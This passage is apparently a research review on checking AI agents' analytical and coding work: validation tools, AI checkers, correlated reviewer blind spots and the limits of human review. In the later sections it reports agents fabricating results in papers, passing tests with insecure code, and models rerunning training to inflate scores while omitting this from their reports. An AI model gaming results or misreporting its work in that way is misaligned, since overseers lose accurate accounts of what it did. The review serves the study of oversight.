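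In RADAR, the agent works through typed operations, which are requests with a fixed form. The eight types include loading a table, inspecting a column and running a database query. A query must name its input tables and its output. RADAR records what each operation returns, such as the number of rows, and compares later operations with those records.

Suppose an agent filters a table for the country "United States", but the table uses "USA". The query would run but return no rows. RADAR rejects the filter only if it has a complete list of the values in that column and "United States" isn't among them. It confirms that the list is complete by checking that it has as many different values as the column. If the agent has seen only a preview, RADAR allows the filter, because the value could be further down the table.

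Another rule covers the two top-five rankings that DS-STAR merged into a 25-row table. RADAR has recorded that both tables have several rows, and the query doesn't say how to pair them, so RADAR rejects it before it runs. The agent must then either add a pairing condition or confirm that every combination is intended. On this task, the agent paired the entries by rank. If a result is suspicious but could be right, such as an empty table, RADAR sends the agent diagnostics and lets the agent decide what to do.

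| Results on 1,054 tasks | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with no answer delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, share of delivered answers | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation, share of delivered answers | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection, share of delivered answers | 17.6% | 15.6% |

In absolute numbers, transformation errors such as the faulty merge fell from about 120 to 38, accounting for roughly 70% of the drop in silent errors. Scope errors, such as using the wrong file or rows, fell only from about 171 to 161 and made up more than half of the remaining silent errors.

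Rejecting operations also accounted for only part of RADAR's advantage. Before the analysis starts, RADAR shows the agent relevant rows and passages from the files and how much of each file it has inspected. When Yan and colleagues switched off the checks, feedback and automatic repairs, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they removed the initial evidence but kept the checks, errors rose to 409, about as many as DS-STAR made. Giving an agent better information at the start may therefore matter at least as much as rejecting its operations later.

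The main experiments all used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and most of the tasks didn't involve training a model. On the machine learning tasks in one benchmark, RADAR scored 62.6% and DS-STAR 58.8%. RADAR's lead was larger for data preparation, where it scored 42.4% and DS-STAR 33.6%.

### Contradictions and false premises

The difference between transformation and scope errors makes sense because a program can reject an operation only if it conflicts with something on record. The merge of the two rankings conflicts with the recorded row counts, but a wrong choice of scope often has no such conflict. Suppose a manager asks about pump failures in March, and the agent selects the failures that mechanics logged in March instead of those that happened then. The column exists, the dates are valid, and the query returns plausible rows, so only the manager could tell that it answers the wrong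 question.

Zhang argues that no mechanism inside a data system can establish whether a query matches what the user needed. Checks can stop some wrong plans from doing harm, but they don't make the agent less likely to choose one. Zhang suggests recording the agent's interpretation with each result and checking with the user when plausible interpretations lead to different answers.

The stale factor is a similar problem. In Zhang's framework, software can certify claims about a database but not about the world. A program can confirm that the manual gives a factor of 1.0, but not that the sensors still match the manual.

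Better records would let software catch more contradictions. Zhang recommends recording the conditions under which a result was produced at the point where it is produced. For example, a database that returns 100 of 343 matching accounts should attach the total, so that a program can reject the claim that there are only 100. If 12 of the 100 returned accounts also meet a second criterion, the number that meet it among all 343 is between 12 and 255, because any of the other 243 might meet it too.

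Zhang would apply these checks at the points where a result leaves the system, triggers an action or goes into storage. The agent could explore freely until then. In the pump pipeline, one such point is when stage 1 saves its converted readings.

Any test of such software also has to count refusals, since a system that never answers makes no mistakes. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of requests hit a fault, an agent with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without it, the agent would answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong. Using SilentGuard is clearly better for a repair schedule, but an analyst who only wants a rough idea might prefer the agent without it.

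Passing a check can also mislead people about what it covered. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,030 runs in which agents wrote or repaired code with security problems. In 170 of them, the code passed the available functional tests but had a security weakness. In one case, a program built operating-system commands from users' input. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and the tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

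All the runs used GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, and the researchers chose some tasks to find more kinds of failure, so the rate is a poor guide to current agents. But a newer model could still pass a test that includes no harmful inputs. Similarly, a manager who sees "all inputs validated" on a pump report might not ask about the calibration factor, even if the software had checked only the factor's format and source.

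## The case for using other AI models as checkers

An expiry date is the only automatic rule that would have caught the outdated pump factor, and someone would have had to write that rule beforehand. A second AI model could read the sensor manual, the code and the report together, notice that the manual dates from 2019, and look for something newer without a rule for that case.

The main argument for AI checkers is that agents produce more work than people can read. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) released TRAVERSE, a test set of 1,423 agent runs with 44,341 steps. Reading them all at one minute per step would take about 740 hours, or more than 18 working weeks. Rahman and colleagues also argue that finding mistakes is a trainable skill. If so, a small, cheap model could check everything an agent does, and do it better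 than a large general model.

### Finding the first mistake

TRAVERSE comes from a larger collection of 2,518 runs. In most of them, agents fixed software bugs or completed command-line tasks. The rest were bioinformatics analyses. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. AI models then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and command-line runs into types.

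After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, their written reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. In software runs, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, nearly 14 times as many. In computer use, the shares were 5.3% and 58.1%, a factor of about 11. These ratios overstate how much one mistake causes the next, because hard runs contain more mistakes of every kind. About 84% of the failed runs ended on a step that looked correct, so a checker that reads only the end of a run will often find nothing wrong.

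The researchers then asked six general AI models to find the first wrong step in each run. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on failed software runs, finding the step in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did best on failed computer-use runs, finding it in 32.3%. On the much shorter bioinformatics runs, GPT-5.5 found it in 63.2%. All six models have newer successors, which would probably do better.

| Software runs | Found the exact step | Came within three steps | Flagged a failed run | Flagged a correct run |
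|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 70.6% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 82.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 31.7% | 17% |

The last column follows from the other results that Rahman and colleagues report. They describe recognising a failed run as much easier than locating the mistake, with F1 scores for recognition of up to 69.9% for software and 88.2% for computer use. An F1 score combines the share of failures a checker finds with the share of its warnings that are right. But 51% of the software runs and 75% of the computer-use runs had failed, so a checker that called every run a failure would score 67.5% and 85.7%, only slightly below the general models' best scores.

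### Training a small checker

Rahman and colleagues then trained their own checker, Scout. It has 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, which makes it tiny by current standards. The training had four steps:

1. They collected 1,904 software and computer-use runs in which every step had a label, correct or wrong.
2. A larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, saw the labels and wrote an explanation for each one. The researchers kept an explanation only if its verdicts matched all the labels.
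3. Scout learned to reproduce these explanations.
4. Scout wrote its own analyses, four at a time for each run, and received a reward for verdicts that matched the labels.

Most steps in a run are correct, so a checker can look good by approving everything. Scout's reward therefore multiplied the share of correct steps it approved by the share of wrong steps it caught. Suppose a run has 20 steps, two of them wrong. A checker that approves all 20 gets 1 × 0 = 0, whereas averaging the two shares would give it 50%. A checker that catches one of the wrong steps but also flags two of the 18 correct ones gets 0.89 × 0.5 ≈ 0.44. On failed runs, this product made up 70% of the reward. The other 30% depended on whether Scout recognised that the run contained a mistake.

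Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the general models do. Part of the advantage may come from Scout having learned what these annotators count as a first mistake, since the general models often missed by only a few steps.

When agents attempted each task several times and Scout picked the attempt it rated most likely to be right, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 75.6% to 78.0% on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. On bioinformatics tasks, which Scout was not trained on, it rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the attempts instead, the success rate was 84.3% on Terminal-Bench and 75.8% on SWE-bench.

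The command-line result is impressive for such a small model, although it amounts to only seven or eight extra tasks out of 89. The software result is less convincing, because Scout gained 12 tasks out of 500 and an older general model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, came within three tasks of it.

Picking the best attempt doesn't help if every attempt contains the same error. An agent that built the pump pipeline five times from the same manual would use a factor of 1.0 each time, and Scout could only choose among five models trained on wrong labels. Scout's training might even lead it to approve the factor, because the researchers counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. By that definition, using 1.0 is arguably not a mistake if the only document the agent has found gives that value.

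### Reviewers without an independent answer

Cuadron and Gupta, who used chains of 20 requests to show how unchecked mistakes spoil later work, also tested whether agents could catch such mistakes by reviewing code. They took 109 wrong pieces of code from each of ten models and paired each piece with correct code that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 pieces and had to accept or reject each one.

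The reviewers had the request and the finished code, and they could write and run their own tests for up to 45 minutes. They did not know who had written the code, and they could not see the hidden tests that determined whether it was correct. On average they were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs in which both verdicts were right |
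|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

The Claude, GLM and Kimi models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Switching models could make a company's checker stricter or more lenient, but would improve its accuracy very little.

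Being able to run the code hardly helped the reviewers. In 94% to 98% of reviews, the reviewer's own tests ran and exercised the code, and counting only those reviews changed no rate by more than two points. The reviewers had to infer what the code should do from the same request the author may have misread.

The experiment was harder than an ordinary review. All the wrong code had already got past an author who had almost always tested it, so the obvious mistakes were gone. Some of that code may also have been defensible. When AI judges examined 4,787 failed requests from the same project, they attributed 795 (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it, and no reviewer could have known about those requirements.

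Rahman and colleagues also saw how much outside evidence matters when agents work on their own tasks. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests pointed them to the error. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but had less useful feedback, and solved only 19%. The researchers consider this comparison tentative because it uses smaller samples.

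### Comparing two records

AI checkers do better when they can compare two records that should agree. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe a tool that compares the numbers in a research paper with the paper's code. A coding agent lists every reported result as a separate claim, then searches the code and any stored logs for contradictions. If it still can't tell whether a claim is correct, it runs the experiment.

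FabScore checked 6,978 claims in 144 papers written by AI systems. It verified half of them, could not settle 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabrications. Chen and colleagues use that word for any mismatch between a paper and its data, code or results, so the 21.2% includes programming errors as well as invented values. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, which the code had produced by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. The fabrication rate ranged from 53.6% of claims for MLR-Agent, released in 2025, to 0.4% for FARS, released in 2026, so the average is a poor guide to current systems.

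AI researchers examined every mismatch that FabScore reported in 30 of the papers. They confirmed 142 of 144 (98.6%) when FabScore ran on Claude Code and 270 of 337 (80.1%) when it ran on Codex. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code because it raised so few false alarms.

They did not measure how many mismatches FabScore misses, but these numbers allow a rough estimate. Codex found 128 more confirmed mismatches than Claude Code in the same papers. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code found at most 142 of 270 mismatches, or 53%. Its warnings are very reliable, but a paper without warnings could still contain many mismatches.

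Checkers without the code did much worse. Some of the papers were submissions to a conference that used AI reviewers, which commented on only 13.8% of the 1,027 mismatches that FabScore found there. When they did flag one, it was usually because the text contradicted itself. The comparison favours FabScore because it leaves out any problems that only the reviewers found. But the result is consistent with the earlier test, in which an AI auditor did about as well as chance with only a paper and much better with the logs and code.

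*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the tests used to evaluate agents. Its tool, BenchGuard, gives a model four parts of a test: the instructions, a reference solution, the scoring program and the description of the computing environment. The model then checks them for inconsistencies. In one test, the instructions told agents to analyse a 1,000 Hz recording, but the reference solution read a different file, recorded at 100 Hz. Several rounds of human review had missed the mismatch.

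BenchGuard can also expose assumptions that nobody has written down. One reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models Tu and colleagues tried pointed this out, although experts who reviewed the test had not commented on it. An auditor of the pump pipeline could use the same method to compare the code with the company's description of how it handles missing or faulty readings.

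Seeing how agents had attempted the tests also helped some checkers. On a science benchmark with 12 confirmed defects, GPT-5.4 found seven from the test materials alone and ten when it also had an agent's program and results. Claude Opus 4.6 went from ten to eleven, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at seven. The list of defects came from BenchGuard's own findings, so these figures are useful for comparing the two conditions but not for judging how many defects the tool misses. On a second benchmark, the extra evidence had mixed effects.

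However, two records can agree and both be wrong. FabScore would probably mark the pump report's 90% recall as verified, because the code does produce 90%.

### Narrow questions

FabScore checks one number at a time, and AI models seem to handle narrow questions like that better than general requests for an opinion. In the experiment with broken tools, an AI judge asked whether whole answers were made up rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

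*A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to the pump case. Its checker reads the log of an agent that builds machine learning models and scores each decision on five criteria, including whether it suits the data and whether it risks leaking test data into training. The researchers planted faults in 75 of 125 decisions on five ordinary data tables. In some, the agent scaled the data before setting the test set aside. In others, it shuffled records that should have stayed in time order, or used the right answer as a model input.

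The checker caught 68 of the 75 faults and raised five false alarms on the 50 sound decisions. Most of the planted faults were textbook mistakes, which a model can recognise without knowing anything about the company. The checker mainly missed faults that left no explicit sign in the log, and a stale calibration factor would be one of these.

Wrong decisions are presumably far rarer in real pipelines than in this test, where they made up 60% of the total. If only 5% were wrong and the checker performed as well as it did here, about a third of its warnings would be right.

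Du and colleagues also reran parts of the pipelines with 45 alternative decisions to see which choices mattered most. Changing the model altered the final score by 2.7% on average, while changing the data preparation altered it by 0.7%. In the pump pipeline, a company that assigned its checkers by this ranking would send most of them to the wrong stage, because an error in data preparation leaves the score at 90%.

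### Checkers with the same blind spots

In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the reviewers were not told which model had written the code. The GPT models still accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. They were also less likely to reject their own correct code. The most likely explanation is that a model interprets a request the same way when it reviews as when it writes, so its own code looks right to it whether or not it is. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a smaller version of the effect, accepting 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'.

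This weakens the common idea that adding checkers can make checking as reliable as a company likes. Suppose a large pipeline contains 100 wrong assumptions and each checker misses 20 of them. If the checkers' misses are independent, a second checker misses 20% of the 20 that the first missed, which leaves four.

Now suppose the builder and all the checkers share 15 of the wrong assumptions, such as a belief that an official-looking manual is up to date. Each checker misses those 15, plus a random five of the other 85.

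| Number of checkers | Errors missed if misses are independent | Errors missed if the checkers share 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 15.0 |

Each checker catches 80% of the errors in both cases, so testing the checkers one at a time would not reveal the problem. The company would have to count how often they miss the same errors.

Using different models helps, but less than independence would suggest. Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard with five models from three companies on 50 bioinformatics tasks, in which experts had previously identified 24 issues. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 of them (54.2%), and the five together found 20 (83.3%). Multiplying the shares that the five models missed gives

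13/24 × 15/24 × 12/24 × 11/24 × 16/24 ≈ 0.05

Together, the models missed four issues, but they would have missed about one if their misses had been independent. Some of the improvement over a single model may also come from having five attempts instead of one, which the company could get by running the same model repeatedly.

Models also tend to make mistakes in the same places when they build. When two models that Cuadron and Gupta tested both failed somewhere in a chain, their first mistakes fell on the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were independent. Hard or ambiguous requests explain part of this overlap, but a reviewer would struggle with them too.

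Du and colleagues tried to avoid shared errors by using GPT-4 to check reasoning written by a Claude model. On 60 short pieces of reasoning, most of which contained a planted error, their checker was right 75% of the time, while a plain judge from the Claude family was right 26.7% of the time. But their checker could also compare the reasoning with logs and code, and it used fixed rules to check numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using a different model. Both models are also old now.

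For the pump factor, a different source of evidence would matter more than a different model. Another company's model will find the same manual and factor of 1.0 if it opens the same shared folder. A copy of the builder could find the current certificate if it had access to the maintenance office's files.

### Setting a task for the checker

More checkers also produce more warnings for people to read. The five-model BenchGuard audit took less than 12 minutes and cost under $15, but it returned 383 findings, many of them duplicates or matters of taste. Tu and colleagues spent just under an hour sorting the 272 that did not match a known issue. They judged 24 to be strong signs of an inconsistency, which they traced to five separate problems. An hour is reasonable for 50 tasks, but a company that ran such an audit on every pipeline every day would soon need a full-time reviewer.

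The company can reduce this work by giving the checker one claim and a way to refute it. If the company only asks whether the pump pipeline is correct, the checker is in much the same position as Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers. It would do better to ask the checker to find every document in the company's files that gives a calibration factor for these sensors, and to list each value with its date and page. Anyone in the maintenance office could then check the list in a few minutes. If the 2019 manual is the only source, the company knows it has to send a mechanic with a handheld meter to a pump.

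## Where the views disagree and what the evidence says

All five views depend on evidence from outside the pipeline. They differ on where a company should look first, whether it can trust its own list of assumptions, how long the problem will last, and how much of the checking people can do.

### Early stages or influential assumptions

Cuadron and Gupta advise people who delegate work to agents to test each piece before asking for anything that builds on it. Singh and Pawar drew a similar lesson from their financial reports. Saltelli and colleagues, like the decision analysts who developed the value of information, would instead start by checking whatever affects the result most, even if it enters at the last stage.

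The table below applies both policies to the pump example. It adds up the values calculated earlier for each check, before subtracting the cost of checking. The figures are illustrative, and a real company would have to estimate its own.

| Number of checks | In stage order | By value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calibration factor: €27,000 | Calibration factor: €27,000 |
| 2 | Adds time zone: €29,000 | Adds number of crews: €47,000 |
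| 3 | Adds learning rate: €30,500 | Adds time zone: €49,000 |
| 4 | Adds electricity price: €30,500 | Adds learning rate: €50,500 |
| 5 | Adds number of crews: €50,500 | Adds electricity price: €50,500 |

With two checks, ranking is worth €18,000 more because the second most valuable assumption, the number of crews, enters at stage 5. If it had entered at stage 2, both policies would have picked the same two checks.

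The totals also leave out the main argument for checking early, which is that one mistake can cause others. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code containing an unverified mistake than on the developers' code. Suppose a wrong time zone had a similar effect and raised the chance of a wrong crew number by 15 points. Checking the time zone would then prevent a further expected loss of

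0.2 × 0.15 × €100,000 = €3,000

That raises the value of checking the time zone from €2,000 to €5,000, still far below the €20,000 for checking the crews. The two checks would be worth the same if there were six later stages, each with €100,000 at stake. Even this calculation overstates the value of checking early, because the later stages of the pump pipeline work correctly even though their data is wrong. A company that expected damage to later stages could also include it in its estimates, and the time zone would then move up the ranking anyway.

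The other argument for checking early is that mistakes become harder to find once later work builds on them. This affects when to check more than what to check. A company can choose its checks by value and make each one as soon as the assumption enters the pipeline, or sooner. For example, it can ask the head of maintenance how many crews there are before the agent writes any code.

None of the studies covered here directly compares the two policies. Researchers could do so by planting faults of different sizes at different stages of several machine learning pipelines and giving every team two outside checks per pipeline. One group of teams would check the first two stages, a second would check the two assumptions that a sensitivity analysis ranked highest, and a third would check at the end, with time to repair what it found. The researchers would then compare the harm from each group's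 remaining wrong decisions.

### Whether the dangerous assumption is on the list

A ranking is worth €47,000 only if the calibration factor is on the list. If the agent never declared it, the two best checks on the list are the crews and the time zone, worth €22,000. Checking in stage order is still worth €29,000, because a mechanic who compares the output of stage 1 with a real reading will notice the wrong factor even if the agent didn't list it.

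| How the company uses two checks | Factor on the list | Factor missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the outputs of stages 1 and 2 | €29,000 | €29,000 |
| Checks the top two items on the list | €47,000 | €22,000 |
| Tests the output of stage 1, then checks the top item left on the list | €47,000 | €47,000 |

Which of the first two policies is better depends on how complete the list is. If *q* is the probability that the factor is on it, ranking is worth €22,000 + €25,000 × *q* on average. That exceeds €29,000 when *q* is above 0.28, so ranking is better even with a fairly incomplete list. The mixed policy in the last row does at least as well as either, but only because the missing assumption belongs to stage 1. If the missing assumption were that every pump number always refers to the same machine, the error would enter at stage 2, and a handheld meter would not reveal it.

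Hardly anyone has measured how complete such lists are. RAND's planners found 65% of assumptions stated in the Army's documents. If *q* were also 65%, ranking would be worth about €38,000. The share could be much lower for dangerous assumptions, because the only ones that later looked important in RAND's examples were unstated.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments that give some idea of what happens when nobody has written a requirement down. They used small sets of Python functions, each containing one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. When finding the bug required knowledge of the business, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. All five reviews criticized how the data was sorted, missed the wrong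 method, and declared the code correct. A panel of four models from three families, also without a specification, had the same range of detection rates.

The experiments are too small to give a general rate, with only five functions in each set. They suggest that a reviewer can check a calculation line by line and still question the wrong assumption. A single rate known to be correct would probably have exposed the faulty method, just as a single meter reading would expose the pump factor.

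We still need an estimate of *q*, which should take fairly little work to get. Researchers could ask agents to build pipelines from material containing planted faults and have each agent write its assumption register before anyone mentions the faults. They would then calculate what share of the faults that changed the final decision appeared on the register. If the share were 90%, companies could rely mostly on ranking. If it were 20%, they would do better to compare outputs with the real world and put less effort into the register.

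### Whether better models will remove the problem

Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he writes that the model still falls well behind people in important areas, but that simple errors and hallucinations no longer explain the gap. If he is right, much of the checking described so far might soon be unnecessary.

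*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents during training, takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that a check can only approximate what people want, because nobody can measure intent directly. It also argues that a stronger agent will eventually outgrow any fixed check, so checks have to keep improving along with the agents. It notes that no existing check is both thorough and hard to game while using few resources.

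Models are getting better at long chains of work. On BOBA-Bench's chains of 20 software requests, completion rose from 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, released less than four months later.

| | Opus 4.8 (May) | Opus 5 (July) | Opus 5.5 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains completed | 39.2% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| Chains with no failed request or broken test at any point | 27.5% | 50.5% | 55.8% |
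| Next request failed, with no earlier request failing | 9.3% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Next request failed, with one earlier request failing | 15.8% | 7.8% | 6.4% |
| Next request failed, with three or more failing | 33.5% | 38.9% | 21.9% |

Opus 5.5 makes far fewer mistakes than Opus 4.8 and fails less often on broken code. But for all three models, the failure rate is 1.7 to 1.9 times as high when one mistake is left unrepaired. Part of this increase is due to harder work, as Cuadron and Gupta found when they controlled for difficulty, and the last row is especially likely to consist of hard projects. Better models therefore clearly make fewer mistakes, but it is much less clear that their failure rate rises by a smaller factor when they build on one.

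Tests on paid work show the same mix of fast progress and frequent failure. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that when the test came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a client's standard. Opus 4.8 later completed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, although some of the increase came from improvements to the software around the models. The projects range from architecture to data analysis, so the figures are only loosely relevant to machine learning.

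The research group Epoch AI runs a closer test, using its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. One task was to run a small experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

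One of the strongest models of its time made this unchecked assumption in an AI evaluation. The code ran and the results could be interpreted, so the agent had no obvious reason to recheck its work. Reading a few of the empty answers would probably have revealed the cause.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six recent models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A strong benchmark score is therefore no reason to skip checking a model's work.

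Models already meet that standard on some simpler work. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. However, a limit set too low is harder to notice than a bad chart, because its effect can be mistaken for a finding.

Some faults are deliberate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip to invent a better way of training a model. The benchmark was a method from a recent paper that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the paper's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Their logs show they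 knew this would inflate the results, but Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, although they also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that these models did far better than models from a year ago would have. The test covers only one research problem, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. But it counts against the idea that ability alone will fix this behaviour, because the models understood what they were doing.

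The pump check would be worth paying for even if the models improved a lot. If a better agent cut the chance of a wrong calibration factor from 10% to 1%, the check would still be worth €2,700, more than 13 times its cost. A better agent might also search the company's files for a newer certificate without being asked, but it couldn't read a paper certificate in the maintenance office.

An experiment could test whether agents miss stale values because they lack ability or because they lack evidence. Successive generations of models would build the same pipelines from material that contains a stale value. In half of the runs, the current value would be somewhere in the files. In the other half, only a person could supply it, and the agent would have to ask. If newer models caught the stale value only when the current one was in the files, better models would reduce the need for reviewers but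 not for outside evidence. If they also learned to ask when it was missing, the case for a separate checking system would be much weaker.

### How much people can review

Most of the data on human review comes from software, where somebody other than the developer normally reviews each pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, before the project accepts it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people should hand this work to agents, because people reading a list of changes on a screen are badly placed to catch an AI model's errors, and because the queue grows whenever agents get faster at writing code, and that pressure turns review into a formality.

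*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) accepts that people can't read every line, but asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. It recommends matching the review to the risk, so a dangerous change might need separate automated tests, a security check, approval by the person responsible for that code, and a trial on a few users. The objection is serious because AI reviewers were right only 53% of the time about finished code.

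*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular open-source projects on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had some human participation.

These numbers are less alarming when compared with those for human authors. Some of the projects had pull requests from both agents and people, which allowed a fairer comparison.

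| In projects with both kinds of author | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any recorded human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Share of reviewed pull requests that only people reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Share of human comments that gave instructions to an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part in reviews about equally often whether a person or an agent had written the code, but they took part differently. About a quarter of their comments on agents' work told an agent what to do next. The rest may not have been careful reviews, because Duma and colleagues put short approvals in the same category as detailed criticism. They also point out that a maintainer may read a change without commenting, so a lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody read it. They did not measure whether the reviews caught errors.

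In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's internal records to follow 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated reviews covered more of them than human reviews did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

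The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did fixes after acceptance. One reading is that people had been reviewing more than they needed to, which may be true for faults that crash a program or annoy a customer. But a silent error like the one in the pump example would not show up in these figures, because developers don't reverse a change that seems to work. A flat rate on twice as many changes also means about twice as many reversals. He et al. studied a company with unusually generous access to AI tools, so most companies have probably seen a smaller increase in output.

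Each review of AI-written code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. In the paper's own survey of 239 practitioners, reviewers said they were willing to spend time on AI-written code if it came with a clear purpose, a limited scope, real evidence of testing and a person accountable for it. When any of these is missing, the reviewer has to do that work.

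Reviewers who doubt AI-written code don't seem to check it differently. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), also based on 239 practitioners and probably on the same survey, found that most of them initially trusted AI-written changes less than changes written by people, but reported checking both in largely the same ways. Both papers rely on reviewers' own accounts, and people may well overstate how carefully they check.

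Other evidence suggests that people reject much of agents' work when they are involved throughout. *Beyond Code Generation* cites SWE-chat, a study of coding sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in the project, and users objected in 44% of their turns. This is better evidence about human oversight than the GitHub data, but it comes from people who worked alongside an agent. Someone who receives a finished pipeline has not had those exchanges with the agent.

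Evidence on what reviewers miss is more limited. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several remarked that the AI reviewers had opened the analysis code and found problems there. One wrote that a human reviewer would not have done so, and that if the AI reviewer had read the code correctly, the paper's core data was wrong. Another admitted to not reading code regularly because it takes too long. These individual comments don't measure how often reviewers miss errors, and the scientists did not always confirm the AI reviewers' findings. Still, a reviewer who reads only the paper would miss a wrong constant in the code.

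*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats approval without checking as a problem of design, not discipline. To check a change, a reviewer has to work out what it should do, run the tests and compare the results, whereas approving it takes one click. Telling reviewers to be careful does little to reduce that difference in effort. The paper reports that participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. It also cites a system at the payments company Stripe that produces more than 1,300 pull requests a week, and notes that this figure doesn't show whether human approval ever changes a decision.

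How much review a company needs also depends on how it chooses what to review. Suppose the pump company has one reviewer with time for 20 checks a week, and every pipeline resembles the pump example. With five pipelines a week, the reviewer can make four checks on each, covering €50,500 of value per pipeline. If the agents double their output, the reviewer can make only two checks per pipeline, but choosing the most valuable ones still covers €47,000. If output doubles again, the reviewer can make only one check per pipeline, and even the most valuable one covers just €27,000.

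To find out how much reviewers can check, researchers would need to count the errors they miss. They could plant wrong values in agent-built pipelines and give reviewers 15, 30 or 60 minutes per pipeline. Half would receive the code and the report. The other half would receive three claims to check, each with the document or measurement that could refute it. If extra time helped the first group very little, hiring more reviewers would not solve the problem. If the second group caught most of the errors in 15 minutes, the limit would depend more on what companies ask reviewers to read than on how many reviewers they have.
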